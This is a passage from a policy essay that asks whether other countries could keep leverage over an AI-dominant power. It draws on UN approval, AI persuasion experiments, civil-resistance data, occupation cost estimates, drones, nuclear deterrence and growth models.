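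UN approval can also affect support among the attacking country's own voters. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004) examined American military disputes since 1945 and found that Security Council support added as much as 9 percentage points to the rise in the president's approval rating. In a Gallup poll days before the Iraq invasion, nearly six in ten Americans were ready to invade within a week or two. Only 54 percent favored invading if the Council rejected a resolution, and 47 percent if the government did not ask for a vote. Once the war had begun, Gallup found 72 percent in favor, so the lack of UN approval seems to have mattered much less by then.

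Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and colleagues used an experiment to separate the effect of approval from everything else that differs between wars. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (2011), they asked Americans about a possible intervention in East Timor and varied which institutions endorsed it. Endorsement mattered most to people who had little confidence in the president. They seem to have used it as a second opinion on whether the war was sensible. Chapman has argued in other work that such an opinion carries more weight when it comes from a body whose members often disagree with the United States.

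An AI-dominant power might therefore get little benefit at home from the approval of countries that could not safely refuse. Any benefit would also depend on its government caring what voters thought. If robots fought a war at little risk to citizens, voters would probably have less reason to demand an independent judgment from abroad.

International approval can also bring money and troops. The UN authorized the 1991 war to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and other countries paid about $54 billion of its roughly $61 billion cost. The United States received far less help when it invaded Iraq in 2003 without explicit UN authorization. Such help saves a lot of money for a government that has to pay soldiers and buy fuel, but it would matter little to a power that could out-produce everyone else.

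### Hegel on extracted approval

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued in *The Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that acknowledgment from someone you dominate is worth little. He imagined two people who each want the other to acknowledge them as free and independent. They fight, and one gives in to save his life. The winner becomes a master and the loser his bondsman. The master is now acknowledged, but by someone he regards as little more than a thing, so the acknowledgment can't give him what he fought for. The bondsman meanwhile does the work, recognizes his own ability in what he makes, and gains an independence of mind that the master lacks.

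Many rulers have been content with a show of submission or support, even if it wasn't sincere. After 1609 the Japanese domain of Satsuma controlled the Ryukyu Islands, but the islands' kings kept sending tribute to China and hid the Japanese officials when Chinese envoys visited. The Chinese court accepted the kings' formal submission for more than two centuries. In October 2002 Iraq announced that Saddam Hussein had won a referendum with 100 percent of the vote on a 100 percent turnout. By contrast, a ruler who, like Hegel's master, valued only the good opinion of free people would have a reason to leave some countries free.

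Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) explains why a ruler might want praise that nobody believes. Syrians under Hafez al-Assad had to act as if they revered a president whom officials called, among other things, the country's premier pharmacist. Making people repeat absurdities showed them, and everyone watching, how much the regime could control their behavior. On this account the ruler wanted a display of obedience rather than esteem. Such cases therefore do not refute Hegel, but they do mean that a ruler can be satisfied without leaving anyone free.

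Some leaders want esteem from people who can refuse it, but this hasn't given those people much influence. Trump campaigned openly in 2025 for the Nobel Peace Prize, which a committee in Norway awards, and did not get it. In January 2026 he wrote to Norway's prime minister, who has no say over the prize, that because he had not received it he no longer felt obliged to think purely of peace. That month he threatened eight countries, including Norway, with tariffs over Greenland.

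### Whether AI could manufacture consent

Hurd defines legitimacy as a belief and says that it implies nothing about whether the rule is just. If AI persuaded people to hold that belief, it would therefore reduce a ruler's need for policing just as much as if they had reached it by themselves. It would be worthless to Hegel's master, though, because he needs recognition from people with independent minds.

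AI systems are already better than expert humans at changing opinions in a written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points more than champion debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, AI raised much more money for a charity than canvassers whose firm had spent years collecting for it.

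The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

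Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Covert persuasion has changed opinions much less than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten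 times the effect of the covert argument.

If covert persuasion kept adding a point every eight weeks, it would add 13 points in two years. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found suggests the actual gain would be much smaller.

Open persuasion works only on people who agree to talk. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters targeted by one American campaign's chatbots answered them. At that rate, a government that messaged a million people abroad would get 17,000 replies. If the conversations worked as well as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 3,600 people would change their minds. If the effect then faded as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 500 would still hold the new view several months later.

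Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion did not visibly affect the 2026 midterm elections, because Republicans bought about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls had predicted. This evidence is weaker, because many other things influence elections and an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections as a chatbot can.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracies because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. An occupying government could, for example by making people talk to its AI every month to renew a permit or collect a ration. Neither experiment tested forced, repeated conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a study from April 2026, found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behavior as well as on opinions, but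 its participants were also volunteers.

People may resist when they know someone is trying to change their minds. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) surveyed people in the United States and Britain, who considered political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when its purpose was to persuade. Their willingness to take part fell only slightly, and the drop in the United States was not statistically significant. People forced to listen to a foreign ruler would probably object more strongly. They are also likely to care more about who governs them than the volunteers did about an economic policy.

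Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI-dominant power that ran a country's news, schools and chatbots could manipulate people without having to win an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever builds the most capable models could decide which positions those models argue for. A country that relied on foreign chatbots would leave that decision to the supplier.

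### How approval does on the five tests

Willing obedience and sincere esteem give others less leverage over a ruler than they seem to, because a ruler who can't seize them can often do without them. Cheap surveillance replaces much of the need for willing obedience, and staged displays have satisfied many rulers who might have wanted sincere esteem. A government can also get recognition from other states by offering something in return. In December 2020, Morocco agreed to normalize relations with Israel, and in return the United States recognized its claim to Western Sahara, a disputed territory Morocco had occupied since the 1970s.

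Ordinary people can withhold willing obedience, as workers can withhold labor, but each person's private disapproval is invisible and does the ruler almost no harm until many people act on it. Only governments can withhold recognition. They have coordinated on this better than oil producers or the hosts of military bases usually have, and have refused to recognize Northern Cyprus for more than forty years. Refusing recognition does them little harm, so few have a reason to grant it. It also hurts the occupier less than an oil embargo would.

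How much a government needs approval depends partly on what its leaders value, and that can change quickly. During the 1920s Japan held a permanent seat on the League of Nations Council and took some pride in it. It announced its withdrawal from the League eighteen months after its troops moved into Manchuria. By then the army had far more influence over policy than the diplomats who had cared about the seat. New Zealand's government moved in the opposite direction in the 1970s, when it began to take seriously the Treaty of Waitangi, which one of the country's chief justices had dismissed a century earlier. A new leader can stop wanting foreign approval within a day of taking power, while a country that needs to buy copper will still need it.

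## Conflict data on the cost of resisting an automated power

A ruler who does not mind being hated may still want to avoid a revolt, because revolts are expensive to suppress. People abroad could therefore have some leverage even if they had nothing to sell and the ruler did not want their approval, but they would have to make ruling them cost more than it brought in.

### What suppression costs

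A ruler pays for suppressing resistance in at least seven ways, and automation would reduce some of these costs much more than others.

| Cost | During cognitive automation | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' lives | About the same, since people still patrol | Close to zero |
| Money | Somewhat lower, with fewer analysts and clerks | Much lower |
| Lost output | Strikes by miners and dockers still hurt | None where robots do the work |
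| Damaged assets | About the same | Still a cost, though robots repair things faster |
| Information | Software reads messages, but people recruit informants | Lower, though some plans stay hidden |
| Unrest at home | About the same | Lower, since few citizens fight or die |
| Outside retaliation | Depends on the victims' allies and weapons | Small, except from nuclear states |

Soldiers' deaths matter to governments partly because voters notice them. John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. Harm to foreigners seems to bother voters less. In a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, 58 percent of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists in countries such as Pakistan. These strikes risked almost no American lives.

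Automation would weaken strikes more than it would weaken sabotage. A strike loses its force once robots can do the strikers' work. Sabotage hurts whoever owns the equipment, and an automated power would own a lot of it. A mine run entirely by robots would still need a power line and a road to the coast, which a few people with explosives could cut.

### Campaigns from 1900 to 2006

The best-known data on resistance cover 323 campaigns, most of which tried to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) found that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. It counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. A campaign that won only a large concession, such as limited autonomy, was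 a "limited success". Campaigns still under way in 2006 counted as failures, including West Papua's resistance to Indonesia, which began in 1964.

Stephan and Chenoweth attribute the greater success of nonviolent campaigns to participation and defections. More people are willing to join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a large movement puts more pressure on a government. A government is more likely to lose supporters when it shoots unarmed people than when it shoots rebels. Soldiers and officials can change sides more safely if the movement isn't trying to kill them. Among campaigns that met a violent crackdown, the nonviolent ones had more than six times the odds of succeeding rather than failing.

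Defections, meaning large-scale disobedience by the security forces, had by far the largest effect in the study, multiplying a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by about 46. Leaving limited successes aside, a campaign with a 20 percent chance of success without defections would have about a 92 percent chance with them. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the exact number is unreliable.

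However, nonviolent methods did not make defections significantly more likely, which is a problem for the theory. Security forces defected in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without them. The figure for successful violent campaigns was 32 percent. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may have changed sides instead, as they did in many of the Eastern European revolutions of 1989. Cognitive automation would end officials' power to influence the outcome by changing sides well before soldiers lost theirs.

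Nonviolent campaigns also did better against more democratic governments. Each additional point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10 raised a campaign's odds of success by 23 percent, so the odds were almost three times as high against a government five points more democratic. People abroad would therefore have a reason to care whether the AI-dominant power remained a democracy.

Support from foreign governments nearly tripled violent campaigns' chances of success but made no measurable difference to nonviolent campaigns. Rebels against an AI-dominant power would have trouble finding a foreign sponsor, since no other state could match the power they were fighting.

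### The fall in success since 2010

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the data to 2019 and used a stricter deadline, counting a campaign as a success only if it won within a year of its peak. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent of the time after 2010. Violent campaigns succeeded only 8 percent of the time after 2010.

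Chenoweth attributes the recent decline in the success of nonviolent campaigns mainly to changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 percent after 2010. In a country of 40 million, that is a drop from about 1.1 million people to 520,000. Recent movements have also relied on demonstrations and made less use of general strikes, which disrupt a government more.

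Governments may also have become better at anticipating and suppressing protest. According to Waging Nonviolence (2017), a news site about protest movements, Chenoweth earlier suggested that regimes were doing more to keep elites loyal, infiltrate and divide their opponents, and defend their legitimacy. In the 2020 article Chenoweth still accepts that governments may have improved, but finds the changes in the movements a more compelling explanation. Infiltration used to require agents who could pass as activists for months. AI could do much of this online and join every group at once.

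More violence against protesters is probably not the main reason. Peace Science Digest reports that governments used some lethal force against 92 percent of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, up from 80 percent between 1900 and 2006. But mass killings, which 23 percent of nonviolent campaigns faced between 1955 and 2013, had recently become less common.

### How far to trust the campaign data

Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their list probably favors success, since movements that a government crushes early are rarely recorded. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns would fall from 53 to 26 percent only if there were about 104 unrecorded failures for every 100 campaigns on the list. That is a lot, but police in a dictatorship may well stop more movements than historians hear of. The violent campaigns came mostly from a database that includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle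 deaths, so small failed rebellions are missing too.

It can also be hard to tell which campaigns were nonviolent. According to Mason and Falk's *Assessing Nonviolence in the Palestinian Rights Struggle* (2016), the Israeli army classed 97 percent of the activities in the first Palestinian intifada as nonviolent, while the Israeli government argued that throwing stones was violence. Mason and Falk, who sympathize with the Palestinian cause, consider stones thrown at armored vehicles closer to a symbolic gesture. They also cite the view that throwing stones is a step toward violence for people who used to march but a step away from it for people who used to shoot. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley's *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) found that riots made political liberalization more likely in dictatorships. Some of the successes attributed to nonviolence in the data may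 therefore belong to movements that were disruptive and a little violent.

Another weakness is that the data record only whether security forces defected before a campaign ended, not when, so some forces may have deserted a government that was already losing. Defections would then be partly a sign that the campaign was winning rather than a cause of its victory. And if people choose peaceful methods mainly where they expect the government to hold back, some of the success attributed to nonviolence would be due to the government's restraint.

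None of these campaigns faced an army of machines, so the data don't show how a campaign against one would fare. But even if the 46-fold estimate is far too high, soldiers' willingness to shoot has clearly mattered, and robots would remove a ruler's uncertainty about it.

### When the ruler does not need the protesters

Randle (1994), in *The Dynamics of Nonviolent Action*, lists three ways civil resistance can force a government to give in: too many people defy it for the police to cope, strikes halt the administration or the economy, or the security forces refuse to act. Vidkun Quisling, who led Norway's government under German occupation, had to abandon Nazi indoctrination in schools because the teachers refused to carry it out. AI tutors could have replaced the teachers, although he would still have had to get the children to listen.

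Civil resistance fails more often when the ruler does not need the people resisting. Serbia's leader Slobodan Milošević abolished the autonomy of Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province, in 1989. Miners went on strike, and the government broke the strikes by threatening the strikers with arrest or dismissal. *The limits of prudence* (Clark 2009) cites trade union figures that employers dismissed 146,025 of 164,025 employed Albanians, or 89 percent. Milošević wanted the Albanians to leave and was prepared to let the province's industry collapse, so refusing to work achieved little.

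The Albanians ran their own schools for up to 350,000 pupils and students, opened about 90 clinics and collected voluntary taxes. Clark credits this restraint with keeping their community together and avoiding war in the most dangerous years, but Serbia still ruled them. Foreign governments intervened only after an armed Albanian group began attacking Serbian forces, which responded with massacres. The American-led NATO alliance bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999, and Serbia withdrew from Kosovo. Kosovo escaped Serbian rule because a much stronger power than Serbia intervened for it, and no state would be strong enough to do that for a province of an AI-dominant power.

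Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, had proposed a way around this problem in a 1989 essay on Israel and the Palestinians. He argued that nonviolence fails if the ruler doesn't depend on the protesters, or if the ruler's side sees them as too alien to care about. Even then, protesters can succeed through what he called a great chain of nonviolence, in which they win over people slightly closer to the ruler, who win over others closer still, until the appeal reaches someone whose support the ruler needs. In the United States, Black protesters in the South had little hold over the whites who governed them, but they moved Northern voters, who moved Congress.

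East Timor is a good example because it faced a foreign occupier. Indonesia invaded in 1975, and close to a third of the indigenous population died. By 1980 the Indonesian army had destroyed most of the armed resistance. In 1991 Indonesian soldiers fired on a funeral procession and killed more than 200 people, and a British filmmaker filmed the shooting. Stephan and Chenoweth describe how Timorese activists then concluded that ordinary Indonesians shared their enemy, the dictator Suharto and his army. The activists learned the Indonesian language, studied at Indonesian universities and worked with the opposition there. After Suharto fell in 1998, during an economic crisis, his successor allowed a referendum, and nearly 80 percent of voters chose independence.

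The chain alone was not enough for the Timorese, since foreign pressure and the economic crisis also pushed Indonesia to give up East Timor. Clark thinks the Albanians in Kosovo neglected their potential allies in Serbia, although he doubts those allies could have been decisive. In 1997, when police beat Albanian students marching to reclaim their university, students in Belgrade sent messages of support, and some came to join the next protest.

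People who opposed an AI-dominant power could make the same appeal to its citizens, but a chain of appeals works only if it reaches someone the ruler needs. Indonesia's government needed its people's taxes, work and obedience. A government that got its income from machines and used robots to keep order would need much less from its citizens, so winning them over might not be enough unless they could still vote it out.

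### Arendt on robot soldiers

The philosopher Hannah Arendt argued in *On Violence* (1970) that no government had ever ruled by violence alone. She defined power as the ability of people to act together and violence as the use of instruments to coerce others. Even a tyrant needs secret police and informers willing to work for him. If soldiers stop obeying orders, their weapons are useless to the government, and it can fall very quickly. Arendt thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they would remove the human element and might let one person with a push button destroy whomever he pleased.

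Rulers have already tried to reduce the risk that soldiers will refuse orders by using troops from elsewhere. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army based near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Chinese government court-martialed him and brought in units from distant provinces. Robots would make this unnecessary, because they would have no local ties.

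Arendt's one person with a button is an extreme case, since people would still have to program, repair and direct the machines. The ruler would depend on only a few thousand engineers and officers, who would be easier to reward and watch than a million soldiers. They might still refuse an order, as Xu did, but most of them would be citizens of the dominant power, far from the people they were helping to control.

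Designers could also build machines to refuse orders, as defecting soldiers used to. Forethought proposes that middle powers demand that the United States design its most advanced AI never to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. But Forethought points out that this promise would bind only if the American government could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build a new one. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine, and other countries would have to judge who would win if the government tried to take that power back.

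### An occupation of 40 million people

A common rule of thumb is that an occupier needs at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents. The American army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual included it, after James Quinlivan of the research organization RAND had found similar ratios in British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland. At that ratio, occupying a country of 40 million would take 800,000 troops. If each soldier spent one year there and two years resting and training, the occupier would need an army of 2.4 million, nearly twice as many people as the United States has on active duty.

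The rule is very rough. Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) examined 171 campaigns and found no troop ratio above which success became reliably more likely. British India had fewer than one soldier per 1,000 people because so many Indians worked for it. The rule is more useful as an estimate of how many troops an occupier needs when few people will cooperate.

Suppose each soldier costs $1 million a year, about what American officials assumed for Afghanistan in 2009, and soldiers die at the rate Americans did in Iraq in 2007, when about 900 of roughly 150,000 died. During cognitive automation, AI might replace a quarter of the force, mostly people who rarely get shot at. Later, robots might replace 95 percent of the original force, with two machines for each soldier replaced. Each machine would cost $50,000, last two years and need $10,000 of upkeep a year.

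| | No automation | Cognitive automation | Machines replace 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in the country | 800,000 | 600,000 | 40,000 |
| Machines | 0 | 0 | 1,520,000 |
| Cost per year | $800 billion | $600 billion | $93 billion |
| Cost per resident | $20,000 | $15,000 | $2,300 |
| Soldiers killed per year | 4,800 | about 4,800 | 240 |

By Mueller's rule, public support would be about 20 percentage points higher after 240 deaths than after 4,800. The lower cost could also make some occupations profitable. Iraq earns roughly $2,000 per resident each year from its oil. An occupation at $20,000 per resident would cost ten times the oil revenue, while one at $2,300 would nearly break even. A power that wanted only the oil could pay far less by guarding the wells and ignoring most of the country, as the companies operating off Angola have done.

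If resisters destroyed enough machines to cut their average life from two years to eight months, the yearly cost would rise from $93 billion to about $169 billion, still about a fifth of what soldiers would have cost. To make the machines as expensive as soldiers, resisters would have to destroy each one after about five weeks on average. Losses like that are possible in a war between armies. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in 2022 that Ukraine's small quadcopter drones survived about three flights on average. But Russia's army had jammers and guns to shoot them down, and an occupied population would have much less of this equipment.

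All the prices in this example are guesses, and nobody has built a $50,000 robot that can search a house or calm a crowd. The result depends less on the price than on whether a robot with these abilities exists. Even at $200,000 per robot, the occupation would cost about $207 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the original cost.

### Information from residents

An occupier also has to know whom to arrest. Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that this is the central problem of fighting rebels, who look like everyone else. The occupier can punish the right people only if neighbors who know the rebels inform on them, and neighbors do that mostly where the occupier can protect them from revenge. Punishing people at random often backfires, because someone who may be killed whether or not they obey has less reason to obey and may be safer with the rebels.

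Kalyvas compared villages in the Argolid region of Greece during the German occupation and civil war. Killing was most common where one side was dominant but not fully in control, since people there were willing to inform and there was still somebody to denounce. Where neither side was dominant, people were afraid to inform and fewer died. Many informers were pursuing private quarrels, so their information was often unreliable.

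In *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (2011), Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter modeled counterinsurgency as a trade in which the government offers services such as clean water and residents decide whether to share what they know about the rebels. In data from Iraq, small reconstruction projects reduced attacks, particularly from 2007, when more American troops were living among the residents. Shapiro and Nils Weidmann later found that attacks in Iraq fell where new mobile phone towers went up, perhaps because residents could report rebels without being seen.

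Like labor, information gave ordinary people some leverage, because each resident could withhold it and the army had reason to treat them better to get it. It was one of the few things an occupier needed from the poorest villagers.

Surveillance can replace a good deal of this information. In Xinjiang, a region of western China with a large Uyghur population, police combined data from phones, cameras and checkpoints in a single system. According to a leaked official bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps. In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined a police app connected to the system and found that it treated ordinary behavior, such as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door, as suspicious. The system was a poor way to tell who was dangerous. Kalyvas's argument implies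 that such poor targeting should provoke more rebellion, but he makes an exception for places where rebels are too weak to protect anyone, as they were in Xinjiang.

To monitor families in Xinjiang, China sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with them, ask about their religious habits and look for forbidden books. AI that understands Uyghur could now listen in on many homes through phones, so a government could probably get much of the same information with far fewer visits.

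Surveillance works worst against people who know about it and plan carefully. Before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, its planners avoided phones and told most of the fighters very little. On the morning of the attack, cheap drones dropped explosives on the cameras, communication towers and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan more than a year earlier but thought Hamas could not carry it out. AI might have judged the plan better, but it would have had the same gaps in intercepted communications.

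### Cheap weapons on the weaker side

Drones have greatly helped weaker forces in recent years. Ukraine, with almost no navy, used missiles and explosive drone boats to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from the western part of the sea. In June 2025 it smuggled 117 drones into Russia on trucks and attacked bombers at several air bases, thousands of kilometers from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. The drones cost perhaps a few thousand dollars each, while a bomber costs tens of millions, and Russia no longer makes most of these models.

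The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea from November 2023, in what they called support for the Palestinians. They sank four ships, and traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half as shipping companies sent vessels around Africa. The United States spent more than $1 billion bombing Yemen for over seven weeks in 2025, then accepted a truce in which the Houthis promised only to leave American ships alone. Two months later, the Houthis sank two of the four ships. The attacks did little to change Israeli policy, and Egypt was among the countries hurt most, with its income from the canal falling by about 60 percent in 2024.

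In 2026 Iran did far more damage. After the United States and Israel attacked it on February 28, Iranian drones, missiles and threats stopped most tankers from using the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Oil rose from a little over $70 a barrel to more than $100 within two weeks. American and Israeli aircraft had quickly gained control of the sky and sunk much of Iran's navy, but shipping companies and insurers would not risk a tanker while even one drone might get through. Traffic was still far below normal when the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in early April.

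Shipping is an unusually good target because shipowners can decide not to sail. An AI-dominant power could send uncrewed ships and insure them itself, so it would lose some cargo rather than the whole route. It could also avoid the problem by producing more at home. Its trading partners would suffer more, as Egypt did.

The weaker side's cost advantage may not last. A missile that an American warship fires at a drone can cost $2 million, while the drone may cost $35,000, a ratio of about 57 to 1 in the attacker's favor. Ukraine now shoots down many such drones with small interceptor drones that cost around $3,000 each, a ratio of almost 12 to 1 in the defender's favor. A power that could out-produce everyone else would benefit most from a contest in cheap machines.

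Myanmar's civil war shows how a weaker side can lose an early advantage in drones. After the army seized power in 2021, resistance groups used commercial drones to bomb its outposts, and in late 2023 drones helped an alliance of rebels capture many towns. The army then bought large numbers of drones, mostly from China and Russia, and set up units to fly them. By 2025 it was using them to retake territory. Ukraine has kept up with Russia partly because it has factories, foreign money and a supply of Chinese motors and batteries. Rebels under an AI-dominant power might have none of these, especially if that power controlled the supply of parts.

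Current military plans mostly concern attack rather than occupation. In 2026 the US Defense Department began a program of about $1 billion to buy several hundred thousand small attack drones over two years, with a target price that falls from $5,000 to $2,300 each. Ukraine said in 2025 that it could build more than 4 million drones a year, so it could fill the whole American order in about a month. The department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, of which only about $210 million was for ground vehicles. Armies are therefore automating the killing of people from the air much faster than the work of governing them, which is mostly what the occupation in the example above requires.

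### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons protect a country even if a stronger one needs nothing from it. Deterrence between the nine states that have them depends on the ability to launch a second strike, which requires enough weapons to survive a surprise attack to destroy much of the attacker's country. Submarines provide the safest second strike because they are hard to find at sea. Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks.

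AI could threaten nuclear forces by finding the weapons. It might pick out a submarine's faint traces in data from thousands of underwater sensors, or follow every missile truck by satellite. It could also help with missile defense and with attacks on the computers that carry launch orders. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy.

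An attacker would need to succeed almost perfectly. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Even if missile defenses stopped nine out of ten of the survivors, the chance that at least one warhead got through and destroyed a city would be about 10 percent. To be 99 percent sure of stopping them all, the attacker would need a 99.99 percent chance of stopping each one.

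This calculation is too simple because it treats each warhead separately. A submarine may carry dozens of warheads, so an attacker that misses one boat faces all of them. On the other hand, one breakthrough in detection might reveal every submarine at once.

In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that AI is unlikely to give any state enough confidence to attack. A leader can't test a disarming strike beforehand, and a state that feared one could build more missiles, hide them better or prepare to launch them sooner. Edward Geist, in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), adds that AI would also help the side that is hiding, for example by generating false signals and decoys. Both arguments are convincing for rivals that are fairly close in technology, but weaker for an AI-dominant power, which could improve its sensors faster than a poorer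 state could improve its decoys. Even so, a 1 percent chance of losing several cities is a large risk to take to conquer a country whose minerals could be bought.

Nuclear deterrence also protects against only some threats. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but hardly anyone would believe the threat in a dispute over tariffs or access to AI. Russia's nuclear threats did not stop Western countries from arming Ukraine. The 180 or so states without nuclear weapons have to rely on an ally's, and the ally would be risking its own cities to defend them. A state's nuclear weapons can protect its people from foreign invasion, but not from their own government.

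Forethought suggests that middle powers with nuclear weapons should keep their second-strike capability as a bargaining tool while the AI race is still undecided. It also suggests that American allies should demand "kill switches" that could destroy American data centers if Washington cuts off their access to advanced AI. The United States would have good reason to refuse. If it agreed while it still needed its allies' chips, it would probably look for a way to disable the switches later.

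Britain's position shows how hard it may be to keep a nuclear deterrent independent of the dominant power. Its next missile submarines are due to enter service in the early 2030s and stay in use for at least thirty years, so they would have to stay hidden from whatever sensors exist in the 2060s. Britain can fire its missiles without American permission, but it draws them from a pool it shares with the United States, and American staff maintain them at a base in Georgia.

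## Scenario studies of how long outside leverage would last

A country that controls a refinery or a chip factory has leverage only until its customers can do without it. How long an AI-dominant power would need foreign suppliers depends on how fast it pulled ahead and whether others could copy what it learned. Nobody has seen an automated economy, so researchers have studied the question with growth models and scenarios. In one set of simulations, the leader often ends up a hundred times richer than its rival, while in another model the gap levels off at about fivefold. The results differ mostly because of what each model assumes about growth and copying.

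### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively argues that the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone.

Economies today double about every 30 years, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all work, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up much. He illustrates the idea with this equation:

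Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is initial output, t is the number of years elapsed, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output. Suppose the world consists of two blocs that don't trade with each other, one producing 60 and the other 40, and k is 0.001. The larger bloc initially grows at 6 percent a year and the smaller at 4 percent.

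| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller bloc takes about eight years to reach 60, where the larger one began, and stays eight years behind from then on. An eight-year lead means a larger gap in output when growth is faster. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large. Output in the equation becomes infinite just before year 17, which is impossible, so the equation applies only until a shortage of land, energy or something else slows growth.

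The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely among themselves, they would together form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a leader must start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share alone, since Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight would give the United States about 70 percent. This is weak evidence, because Britain took four centuries to go from 1 percent to 8, and a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output has much less room to grow its share.

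The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the European Union accounts for about 15 percent, Japan for 4 and Britain for 3. Without the EU, the bloc's share would fall to roughly 35 percent. European cooperation could therefore matter a good deal to Washington while the United States alone produced less than half of world output, and much less once it produced more than half.

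Davidson also considers what might happen to the allies afterward. He imagines 100 people with equal shares of output, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who saw this coming might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second reply doesn't apply to an alliance, because no government stands above it to stop its strongest member from leaving.

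### How long a cut-off would hurt

No country can make everything it needs, and chips in particular depend on work done in several countries. Davidson supposes, as an illustration, that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The standard trade formula gives a far smaller loss for the United States, about 1 percent. He argues that a leader could accept even the larger loss, because it would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and an economy that doubled every year or every few weeks would soon recover. The leader could also threaten to end trade to get a better deal, or reduce its trade gradually so that its output never fell.

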